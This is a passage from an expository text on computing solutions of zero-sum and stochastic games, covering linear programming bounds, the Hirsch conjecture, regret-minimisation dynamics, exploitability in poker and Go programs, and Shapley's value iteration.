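$$c\cdot x-\mu\sum_i \log x_i ,\qquad \mu>0 .$$

The logarithm keeps every variable away from 0. As μ shrinks, the minimiser traces a curve, the central path, that ends at an optimal solution. The algorithm takes steps near this curve, reducing μ by roughly a constant factor each time, and finally rounds to an exact solution. In a matrix game, the early points on the path give every action a positive probability, and the probabilities of the useless actions approach 0 as μ falls. Wayne puts the bound for one such method, due to Yinyu Ye, at about n³L operations.

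Both polynomial bounds contain L, so they are not strongly polynomial. For interior-point methods, a sharper analysis would not fix this. Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig constructed families of programs whose central path bends so often that following it closely in straight steps takes exponentially many steps. As *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* recounts, later work extended this result to a broad class of other penalties, which rules out a strongly polynomial method that only follows such a path.

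### A strongly polynomial algorithm and the end of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The number of operations in OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November 2026 does not depend on L. The algorithm answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of mathematical challenges for the century. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm is deterministic, the paper describing it is 58 pages long, and OpenAI formalised key claims in the proof checker Lean.

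The entries of a payoff matrix appear directly as coefficients in the linear program, so the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve a matrix game exactly is now bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns, however long the entries are. Most payoff matrices have short entries, and for them the older methods were already good enough. Long entries arise when the payoffs come from another calculation. For example, a payoff of 1 discounted over 1,000 rounds at γ = 0.99 takes 2,000 decimal places to write exactly. The theorem does not guarantee a fast solution, since a polynomial bound can have a large exponent.

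OpenAI's companion paper of the same day concerns the simplex method. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked how many edges one may need to cross to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. He proposed a limit of n − d for a polyhedron with n facets (its flat sides) in d dimensions. Francisco Santos announced a counterexample on 10 May 2010, as he recalls on his page *The Hirsch conjecture*. It is 43-dimensional, and Huiberts gives its diameter, the most edges needed to get between any two corners, as 1.05(n − d). Exceeding the limit by five per cent made little difference to the simplex method. Researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter of every polyhedron. This conjecture must be true if any method that moves along edges is to have a polynomial bound, since no rule for choosing edges can give a route shorter than the shortest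 path.

The conjecture is false. OpenAI constructed families of polytopes (bounded polyhedra) whose diameter grows faster than any power of the number of facets. Kalai states the theorem for polytopes with only twice as many facets as dimensions. Huiberts explains that the diameter stays superpolynomial even if one step can go between any two corners of the same face, as long as the dimension of these faces grows more slowly than every fixed power of n.

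The same is true of matrix games. Such a polytope can be placed with one corner at the origin and the d facets that meet there along the coordinate planes. The inequalities for the other facets can then be scaled to the form $a\cdot x \le 1$, and the vectors a are the rows of a payoff matrix. Dividing a point x other than the origin by the sum of its coordinates gives a mixture q with $a\cdot q \le t$ for every row a, where t is 1 divided by that sum. Mapping each x to (q, t) turns the polytope, without the corner at the origin, into the set of admissible solutions of the column player's linear program, with the same corners and edges. If the polytope has 2d facets, the matrix is d by d.

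The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension $10^{10^{19}}$, according to Huiberts, so nobody will ever write down that table. She also considers the model of a walk between exact corners "a gross oversimplification" of real simplex software, which commonly shifts the bounds of the constraints slightly. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time, so the shifts now provably help. In small dimensions, even Hirsch's original bound is hard to break. *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (2026) ruled out every candidate it examined that could have led to a counterexample in dimension 9.

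A circuit walk may also cross the interior of the polyhedron, but only in directions that could be edge directions if one shifted the constraints. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that a number of such moves polynomial in n and d always suffices. Nine months later, OpenAI showed that a polynomial number of moves along edges does not always suffice. The circuit theorem did not itself provide an algorithm, because a short route may still be hard to find. Together, the Hirsch result and the obstacle to path-following show that a strongly polynomial algorithm cannot simply trace the central path or walk the edges of the polyhedron it starts with.

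### Why general-sum games are harder

None of this carries over to games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss. Let A hold the row player's payoffs and B the column player's. Olvi Mangasarian and Harlan Stone showed in 1964 that the Nash equilibria are the solutions of

$$\text{maximise } p^{\top}(A+B)\,q-u-w \quad\text{subject to}\quad Aq\le u,\quad B^{\top}p\le w ,$$

where p and q are mixed strategies, u caps what any row earns and w what any column earns. The maximum is 0, and it occurs exactly when both players earn their caps, meaning that neither has a better reply. In a zero-sum game A + B = 0, the term that multiplies p by q vanishes, and the problem splits into the two linear programs from the start of the section. In any other game, the product generally stays, and the problem is no longer linear.

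In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, the complexity class that captures this difficulty. Its model problem is a search through a directed graph whose nodes are the $2^n$ strings of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and short programs compute where the arrows at a given node lead. The input includes a node with an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node exists because the path from the given node must stop somewhere and cannot run into itself. Following the path could take exponentially many steps, though, and nobody knows a general shortcut. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this search in polynomial time.

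Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in that class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the hardness for games with more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two players in 2006. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would therefore solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. This evidence of hardness differs from a proof of NP-hardness, the usual sign that a problem is intractable. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is trivial because one always does. Questions about particular equilibria, such as whether there is one in which both players earn at least a given amount, are NP-hard.

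Linear programming can still find a weaker kind of solution, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their action in the pair. The distribution must give neither player a reason to disobey. This condition is linear in the probabilities of the pairs, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium from the payoff table. Suppose Top with Left gives payoffs of (2, 1), Bottom with Right gives (1, 2), and the other pairs give both players 0. The mediator can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two pairs. Each player then averages 3/2, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. This requires a trusted mediator, which players don't need to use optimal strategies in a zero-sum game.

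### Strategies too numerous to list

In games played over several moves, a pure strategy is a plan that fixes a choice for every situation the player may face. The number of plans grows so quickly with the number of moves that the payoff matrix soon becomes too large to write down.

Wayne uses a small poker game by Harold Kuhn as an example. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in 1 and receives one card. The first player passes or bets 1 more, and the second player responds. If the first player passed and the second bet, the first may fold or call. For each card, the first player has three sensible plans (pass and fold, pass and call, or bet) and the second has four. The players therefore have 3³ = 27 and 4³ = 64 pure strategies, and the matrix has 1,728 entries. With thirteen cards, it would have 3¹³ × 4¹³, or about 10¹⁴.

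One might describe a strategy instead by the probability of each move in each situation. This takes only a few numbers, but the expected payoff then contains products of a player's own probabilities, such as that of passing times that of calling later, and the problem stops being linear. The sequence form replaces these factors by a single weight for each sequence of a player's own moves. Farina and Pipis, in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, trace it to work by Romanovskii in 1962 and to papers in 1996 by von Stengel and by Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel. For the first player holding card 2, the weights must satisfy

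$$x(\text{bet})+x(\text{pass})=1,\qquad x(\text{pass, fold})+x(\text{pass, call})=x(\text{pass}) .$$

Similar equations hold for the other cards, and the second player's weights y obey equations of their own. Each way the game can end contributes its payoff, times the probability of the deal, times one weight from each player. The expected payoff is therefore linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x, as in a matrix game. For fixed x, the second player's best reply minimises the expected payoff, which is a linear program in y. Its dual is a maximisation, which can be combined with the first player's own maximisation into one linear program.

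The size of that program grows in proportion to the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. With thirteen cards, each player has 53 sequences, counting the empty one. To play from the solution, a player converts the weights back into probabilities. For example, the probability of calling after a pass is x(pass, call) divided by x(pass).

In Wayne's optimal strategy for the three-card game, the first player bluffs by betting with card 1 one time in six. With card 2, they always pass, then call half the time if the second player bets. With card 3, they bet half the time and otherwise pass as a trap, calling if the second player bets. The first player still loses an average of 1/18 per hand because the second player has the advantage of responding to their move. The bluffing follows from solving the linear program, without any assumptions about psychology.

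The sequence form requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that without perfect recall, finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard even for a zero-sum game.

A different remedy works when only one player has too many strategies and there is a quick way to find that player's best reply. For example, suppose a smuggler crosses a city of 20 by 20 blocks from the south-west corner to the north-east, always heading north or east, while an inspector watches one of the 840 street segments. The smuggler has about 138 billion routes. The inspector's linear program maximizes v subject to every route meeting the inspector with probability at least v, so it has 841 variables and 138 billion constraints. The ellipsoid method doesn't need the full list, only one violated constraint in each round. Any shortest-path algorithm can supply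 it by treating the inspector's probabilities as street lengths and finding the shortest route, which violates its constraint if its length is below v. A procedure that finds a best reply in this way is called a best-reply oracle. The value of this game is 1/2, which can also be guessed. The inspector watches the two segments at the smuggler's starting point with probability 1/2 each, and the smuggler tosses a coin between the two routes along the city's edge.

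Even a best reply is sometimes NP-hard to compute. Farina and Pipis show that a reply earning at least the value of the game is enough. Suppose that the row player has the enormous set of strategies. Their algorithm uses the ellipsoid method to search for a column mixture that holds every row strictly below the value, although no such mixture exists. For each mixture the method tries, the oracle returns a row strategy that earns at least the value against it. The search fails after polynomially many rounds, and some mixture of the returned strategies is optimal for the row player in the full game. A linear program of manageable size finds that mixture. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden, who had used the idea earlier to compute correlated equilibria, named it "Ellipsoid Against Hope".

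Many programs use a simpler scheme, the double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003. It starts with a handful of strategies for each player and solves that small game by linear programming. An oracle for each player then computes a best reply in the full game to the opponent's current mixture. The method adds these replies to the small game and solves it again. When neither reply improves on the current value, the mixtures are optimal in the full game. Until then, the payoffs from the two best replies give upper and lower bounds on the full game's value, so the method can stop once the gap is small enough. It often finishes with a tiny fraction of the strategies, but in the worst case it adds nearly all of them. Games whose trees are too large even for the sequence form are usually solved approximately, by iterative methods that learn from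 repeated play.

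## Approximate solutions from repeated play

When a game is too large to solve by linear programming, a computer can play it against itself many times and adjust both strategies along the way. The resulting strategies are usually only close to optimal, so one needs a measure of how close they are.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much it falls short of the value against an opponent who plays the best reply to it. For a row mixture p and a column mixture q in a game with value v, the exploitabilities are

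$$v-\min_j\,(p^{\top}A)_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i\,(Aq)_i-v .$$

In rock-paper-scissors with the stronger rock, the value is 0 and the uniform mixture loses 1/3 per round to an opponent who always plays rock, so its exploitability is 1/3. The duality gap is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, and it is 0 exactly when both mixtures are optimal. The value v cancels out of the sum, so one can compute the gap without knowing v.

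Regret measures a record of play instead of a single strategy. It is how much worse a player did over many rounds than with the best single action in hindsight. If the players use mixtures $p_t$ and $q_t$ in rounds 1 to T, their regrets are

$$R_{\text{row}}=\max_i\sum_t (Aq_t)_i-\sum_t p_t^{\top}Aq_t ,\qquad R_{\text{col}}=\sum_t p_t^{\top}Aq_t-\min_j\sum_t (p_t^{\top}A)_j .$$

If the row player mixes uniformly for 300 rounds against an opponent who always plays the stronger rock, the row player expects to lose 100. Always playing paper would have won 300, so the regret is 400.

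### Fictitious play

George Brown suggested fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, in 1949. Each player counts the opponent's past actions and chooses the best reply to their average. Take the 2×2 game with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and let the players open with Top and Left. The row player then chooses Top three more times before switching to Bottom, while the column player chooses Right in rounds 2 to 10. After four rounds, the column player has chosen Left once and Right three times, and mixing them in those proportions limits the expected loss to 1/4. After nine rounds, the row player has chosen Top four times and Bottom five times, and mixing them in those proportions guarantees an expected gain of at least 1/9. The game's value, 1/7, must lie between 1/9 and 1/4.

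Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the bounds always converge to the value. She calls an action eligible in a stretch of rounds if it is a best reply at some point in the stretch. When every action is eligible in a stretch of s rounds, no action's total payoff is far from the best one, and the gap between the players' totals is at most 4as, where a is the largest absolute value of any entry in the matrix. When some action is not eligible, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. Induction on the size of the game shows that the gap grows slowly during such stretches, so the gap divided by the number of rounds tends to 0.

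For an m by n matrix, the proof's bound on the gap after t rounds shrinks very slowly, like $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten actions per player, reaching a gap of 0.01 could therefore take on the order of $10^{36}$ rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for every game, which would reduce this to about $10^4$ rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on breaking ties between best replies adversarially. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed this reliance with a 10 by 10 game that has no ties after the first round and a rate of only $t^{-1/3}$.

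In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) built, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 actions per player, for example, the rate is $t^{-1/8}$. They checked the proof in Lean. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where both players cycle through the three actions in ever longer runs. Each cycle is nine rounds longer than the one before and raises the best action's total payoff by 1. After c cycles that total is about c and the number of rounds is of order c², so the gap shrinks like 1/√t. Each larger game contains the previous one as a block, plus actions that reset the scores so that play repeats long stretches of the old game.

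### Multiplicative weights

Fictitious play stakes everything on one action in each round. A gentler rule shifts probability towards the better actions by degrees. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey the many fields in which researchers have used versions of it. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, apply it to matrix games with entries between 0 and 1. In the terms used here, the column player gives each of n columns a weight of 1 and plays every column with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player updates

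$$w_{t+1}(j)=w_t(j)\,\beta^{\ell_t(j)},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $\ell_t(j)$ is the expected loss that column j would have brought in that round. The row player does the mirror image and raises the weights of rows that would have earned more.

A bound on the regret follows from tracking the total weight. Let L be the player's total expected loss and $L_j$ the total that column j would have brought. Since $\beta^x\le 1-(1-\beta)x$ for x between 0 and 1, a round with expected loss ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-(1-\beta)\ell}$. The total at the end is at least the weight of any one column, so

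$$\beta^{L_j}\;\le\; n\,e^{-(1-\beta)L},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad L\;\le\;\frac{L_j\ln(1/\beta)+\ln n}{1-\beta}.$$

A player who expects T rounds can set $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln n/T})$. The average regret per round is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T},$$

whatever the opponent does, and it tends to 0 as T grows.

Low regret on both sides forces the average strategies towards equilibrium. When one adds the two regrets, the payoffs from actual play cancel. With $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ as the players' average mixtures over the T rounds, this leaves the identity

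$$\frac{R_{\text{row}}+R_{\text{col}}}{T}=\max_i\,(A\bar q)_i-\min_j\,(\bar p^{\top}A)_j .$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the averages, which is at least the min-max minus the max-min. That difference is never negative, and multiplicative weights can make the left-hand side arbitrarily small, so the min-max and the max-min must be equal. This gives another proof of the minimax theorem, without using a separating hyperplane or a fixed-point theorem.

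In Freund and Schapire's version, only one player learns, and the other plays a best response to each mixture. The responder's regret is then at most 0, so the learner's average regret bounds the gap. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 100 actions per player and a target gap of 0.01, the bound's leading term gives T = 2 ln 100/0.01², or about 92,000 rounds, and the smaller term adds about 1,000. If both players use multiplicative weights, their regrets add up and the bound requires about 370,000 rounds.

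A linear program easily solves a game of that size exactly, so repeated play is useful only for much larger games. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so going from 100 actions per player to a million only triples it. It grows much faster with precision, since a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Low regret partly answers the old complaint that optimal strategies are too defensive. In the 2×2 game above, an optimal mixture earns 1/7 per round against a column player who tosses a fair coin, while always playing Top would earn 1. A row player who runs multiplicative weights for 1,000 rounds earns at least 0.81 per round against the coin-tosser, after scaling the bound to payoffs from −2 to 3. By the same bound, no opponent can push the average more than 0.19 below the value. The player gives up a little security for a limited time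 and needs no forecast. However, regret compares the player only with fixed actions, so low regret does not mean that the player has exploited an opponent whose habits change from round to round.

### Why the current strategies can spiral outward

The theorem concerns averages, so the mixtures the players use at any one time may still get worse. When both players use multiplicative weights, their mixtures drift to the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), this happens even in games whose equilibrium uses every action.

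A game with two numbers makes the problem easy to see. One player chooses x and pays xy to the other, who chooses y. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step of size η in the direction that helps most against the other's current number:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t .$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1+η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, the point (x, y) circles the origin about once every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is 145 times as far away as it was at the start. Each player moves in the right direction for the opponent's current position, but the opponent moves at the same time. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) compares this rule with one in which the players take turns. Taking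 turns stops the outward drift, but the point still circles the origin forever.

The averages converge because positive and negative values cancel. Summing the x-updates shows that the average of y over T steps is $(x_0-x_T)/(\eta T)$. With η = 1/√T, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of less than 1.65 over the whole run, so the average of y is at most 2.65/√T times the starting distance. With a fixed η and no limits on x and y, the spiral grows so fast that the averages eventually diverge too.

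Storing an average strategy is easy for a small matrix game, but if the strategy is a neural network, it may mean keeping many old networks and drawing one at random before each game. This is one reason that, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts, researchers have shifted their attention to methods whose current strategies converge.

### Extragradient and optimistic steps

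The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich proposed in 1976, looks ahead. Both players take a trial step, see which way they would want to move from there, and then take that move from their original position. In the xy game this gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)\,x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)\,y_t+\eta x_t .$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 steps is 0.7 per cent of its initial value. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) proves convergence at a geometric rate for suitable step sizes whenever the payoff is bilinear and its matrix is square and invertible.

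Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step. Each player guesses that the opponent's position will change next as it did last time, and so responds to $2y_t-y_{t-1}$ instead of $y_t$. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) credits Tengyuan Liang and James Stokes with proving that this also converges geometrically on bilinear games. In multiplicative weights, this means counting the latest round's losses twice when choosing the next mixture, then removing the extra copy.

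The forecast also makes the players' average strategies converge faster. An optimistic player's regret comes mainly from forecast errors, and when both players change their strategies slowly, one round's losses predict the next round's well. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, gives an upper bound on regret of a constant times log(mn) for an m by n game, however many rounds are played. Dividing by the number of rounds T gives a gap of order 1/T instead of 1/√T, so making the gap ten times smaller takes only ten times as many rounds.

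Players with equal numbers of actions cannot do much better by minimising regret. Tsuchiya proves that for any pair of deterministic learning rules, some payoff matrix makes the larger of the two regrets at least $\frac{1}{24}\min\{T, \log_2 \min(m,n)\}$. The proof builds the matrix while the rules are running. Each round adds a term that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged, so the rules would have made the same choices on the finished matrix. The matrix can even have a saddle point, so the difficulty does not come from having to find the right mixed strategy.

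The optimistic rate assumes that both players see what every action would have earned. If they see only the payoffs of the actions they played, averages can still converge at $t^{-1/2}$, but current strategies cannot do better than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that as one player nears an optimal mixture, the opponent's actions earn almost the same, so it takes more and more rounds to tell which is better. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for current strategies when each player also sees the opponent's action.

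### Counting matrix-vector products

In each round, these methods use the payoff matrix only to compute the expected payoff of every row against q and of every column against p. Researchers therefore measure the work in matrix-vector products, counting one product with q and one with p as a single query. A method that need not keep its regret low can also query mixtures that would be poor choices in play, simply to learn about the matrix.

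For two decades, the best bound for a gap of ε was of order 1/ε, which Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov had reached independently. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026), from the 2025 FOCS conference on theoretical computer science, lowered it to $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$. Their *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026) lowered it further to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$. Both algorithms solve a series of easier games with an added penalty that keeps the strategies stable. If a query brings little progress on the current game, it must have revealed something new about the matrix, which can happen only a limited number of times.

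| Method | Queries for a gap of ε | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Optimistic methods | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | 100 |
| FOCS 2025 | $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | 60 |
| 2026 | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ | 22 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so multiplicative weights appears with 10,000 queries instead of 92,000. Kornowski and Shamir (2024) proved in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* that no deterministic algorithm can beat $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors when the matrix may be arbitrarily large. This settles the number of queries for deterministic algorithms but not the running time, since the new algorithms do more work between queries. Karmarkar and colleagues leave faster running times to future research.

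### Measuring exploitability in large games

A player in a game such as poker can face an enormous number of situations. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies a separate regret-minimising rule in each one. It weights the feedback in each situation by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead there. Small regrets in all the situations then add up to a small regret in the whole game, and the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

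In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a variant of this method to compute a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Its exploitability was below a thousandth of the larger forced bet per hand, so small that a lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish the strategy from a perfect one with statistical confidence.

A computer can find the exact best reply in limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, is too large for this. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) therefore measured exploitability in a simplified version of the game, for one set of four face-up cards. Many researchers have instead let their programs play each other. This is a poor substitute, because program A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

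*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exact exploitability for five large games in under two minutes each. One is the bluffing game liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to choose a move. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the worst-case opponent in poker would know how Sokota plays any given hand, but not which hand he holds.

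The team trained neural networks with seven algorithms in about 7,000 runs. Three of the algorithms were based on fictitious play, the double-oracle method and counterfactual regret minimisation. Three others were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Many researchers had dismissed these methods for hidden-information games because simple self-play can cycle, as in the xy game. None of the game-theoretic algorithms outperformed the policy gradient methods, and most did clearly worse.

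The policy gradient methods probably did not spiral because they limit the size of each update and reward the network for keeping its choices random, which pulls it back from the boundary. In the xy game, adding a pull of strength η towards the origin to the simple rule gives exactly the extragradient step. In most games the pull also shifts the resting point away from the equilibrium, so the method is more stable but the resulting strategy is somewhat exploitable.

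Rudolph and colleagues do not consider their hypothesis proved. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training. Their results are still good evidence against assuming that an algorithm with a convergence theorem for small tables keeps its advantage when a neural network replaces the table.

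### Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Nobody can compute a best reply to a strong Go program, but researchers can train an opponent to look for one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that such opponents beat programs far stronger than any human. They won by steering the game into positions that the programs misjudged, though they did not play well in general. Their main target was KataGo, an open-source program trained largely by playing against itself. The best opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version.

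An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. If both sides play each colour equally often, an optimal strategy wins at least half its games, counting a draw as half a win. A program that loses 97 per cent of its games to an attacker therefore falls short by at least 0.47 of a win per game, out of a possible 0.5.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

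- **Training on known weak positions.** KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the new program, at 8 per cent of the computing cost of the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing budget, won 81 per cent of games, although it did worse when the program searched more positions per move.
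- **A different kind of neural network.** The program lost to the same type of attack, so the original network design was not the cause.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither copy would steer towards. If self-play never reaches a position, a mistake there goes unpenalised during training, and the program can become extremely strong on average without correcting it. Regret bounds, by contrast, assume feedback on every action, and counterfactual regret minimisation needs small regret in every situation.

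The nine rounds of attack and defence resemble the double-oracle method, which stops only when an exact best reply brings no improvement. A trained attacker can only approximate a best reply, so its failure does not put an upper limit on a program's exploitability. For example, the defended program's record against earlier attackers was a poor guide to how it would do against the next one.

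## Stochastic games and Shapley's value

A game tree works only when play has to end. In many games, the players can return to the same situation any number of times, so the tree would be infinite. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 model describes such games with a finite set of states. The next state depends on the current state and the players' choices there, not on earlier play.

### Shapley's model

A stochastic game consists of

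- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions for each player in each state s, from which both players choose at the same moment;
- a payoff r(s, i, j) that the column player pays the row player when they choose actions i and j in state s;
- the probability P(s′ | s, i, j) that s′ is the next state after those choices;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Both players see the current state and remember all earlier rounds. The row player maximises the expected discounted total of the payoffs, and the column player minimises it. Each choice earns a payoff now and shifts the chances of reaching a good state later, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. These two effects often conflict. Shapley used an equivalent model with no discount factor, in which the game stops with some positive probability after every round.

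For example, suppose a smuggler wants to cross a river and a guard has fuel for a single patrol. Each night the smuggler waits or crosses, and the guard rests or patrols. If the smuggler crosses while the guard rests, the smuggler's payoff is 1. If the smuggler crosses while the guard patrols, the payoff is 0. If the smuggler waits while the guard patrols, the fuel is used up and the smuggler crosses behind the boat for a payoff of 1. If the smuggler waits and the guard rests, they face the same choice the next night, but the cargo has lost half its worth, so γ = 1/2.

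A strategy in such a game may depend on the whole history, so each player has infinitely many pure strategies. The minimax theorem for finite tables therefore does not show that the game has a value.

### The Shapley operator

Let v be the game's value to the smuggler at nightfall. If both players hold back, the smuggler faces the same game again with the payoffs halved, which is worth v/2. With v/2 as the payoff for that outcome, tonight's decision is an ordinary matrix game.

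| | Rest | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | v/2 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 0 |

If v is right, it must equal the value of this table. In a game with many states there is one such table for each state. Given any list u of guesses for what the states are worth, fill in the table for state s with the payoff plus the discounted average of the guesses for the next state:

$$G_s(u)_{ij}=r(s,i,j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i,j)\,u(s') .$$

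The Shapley operator Φ replaces each guess u(s) with the value of the matrix game $G_s(u)$. The list of true values should be a fixed point of Φ, meaning that Φ leaves it unchanged.

Φ has exactly one fixed point because it is a contraction: it brings any two lists closer together. Suppose that u and w differ by at most δ in every state. Averages of u and w then differ by at most δ too, so the entries of $G_s(u)$ and $G_s(w)$ differ by at most γδ. An optimal mixture for one of these tables guarantees its value minus at most γδ in the other, and the same holds with the tables swapped, so their values differ by at most γδ. Writing ‖u − w‖ for the largest difference in any state, this means

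$$\|\Phi u-\Phi w\|\;\le\;\gamma\,\|u-w\| .$$

Applying Φ repeatedly makes the changes shrink geometrically, so the lists converge to a fixed point v. This fixed point is unique, because the distance from v to any other would be at most γ times that same distance.

It remains to show that v(s) really is the value of the game that starts in s. Let the row player use, at every visit to a state s, an optimal mixture for the table $G_s(v)$. Whatever the column player does, the expected payoff of the current round plus γ times the worth of the next state is then at least v(s). Chaining this inequality over T rounds gives

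$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big]+\gamma^{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_T)\big]\;\ge\; v(s_0).$$

The last term on the left goes to zero as T grows, so the row player's expected total is at least v(s₀). By the same argument, the column player can keep it to at most v(s₀). Both strategies are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state, but they guarantee these bounds even against opponents who use the whole history.

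The proof requires each payoff table to have a single value. If the payoffs do not sum to zero, a table may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the operator has no unique value to return. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) shows that finding a stationary equilibrium of an n-player discounted game is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players.

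### Value iteration

The proof is also an algorithm:

1. Start with the guess 0 for every state.
2. For each state, fill in the table from the current guesses and solve it with the linear program for matrix games.
3. Replace all the guesses by the new values and go back to step 2.

After k iterations, the guesses are the values of the game stopped after k rounds of play. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) traces the method to Richard Bellman's 1957 algorithm for Markov decision processes, which uses the same kind of operator but takes a maximum instead of the value of a table.

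In the smuggler's game, a table with x in the top left corner has the value 1/(2 − x) when x is below 1. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1/2, 4/7, 7/12 and 24/41, or 0.5, 0.571, 0.583 and 0.585. The limit solves v = 1/(2 − v/2), or v² − 4v + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, about 0.5858. The smuggler's optimal strategy is to wait each night with probability 0.5858, and the guard's is to rest with the same probability.

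How many rounds are enough? If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the initial guess is off by at most that much and each round multiplies the bound by γ. The error is at most ε after

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

rounds. The exact requirement $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)\le\varepsilon$ gives slightly smaller numbers:

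| Discount factor | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
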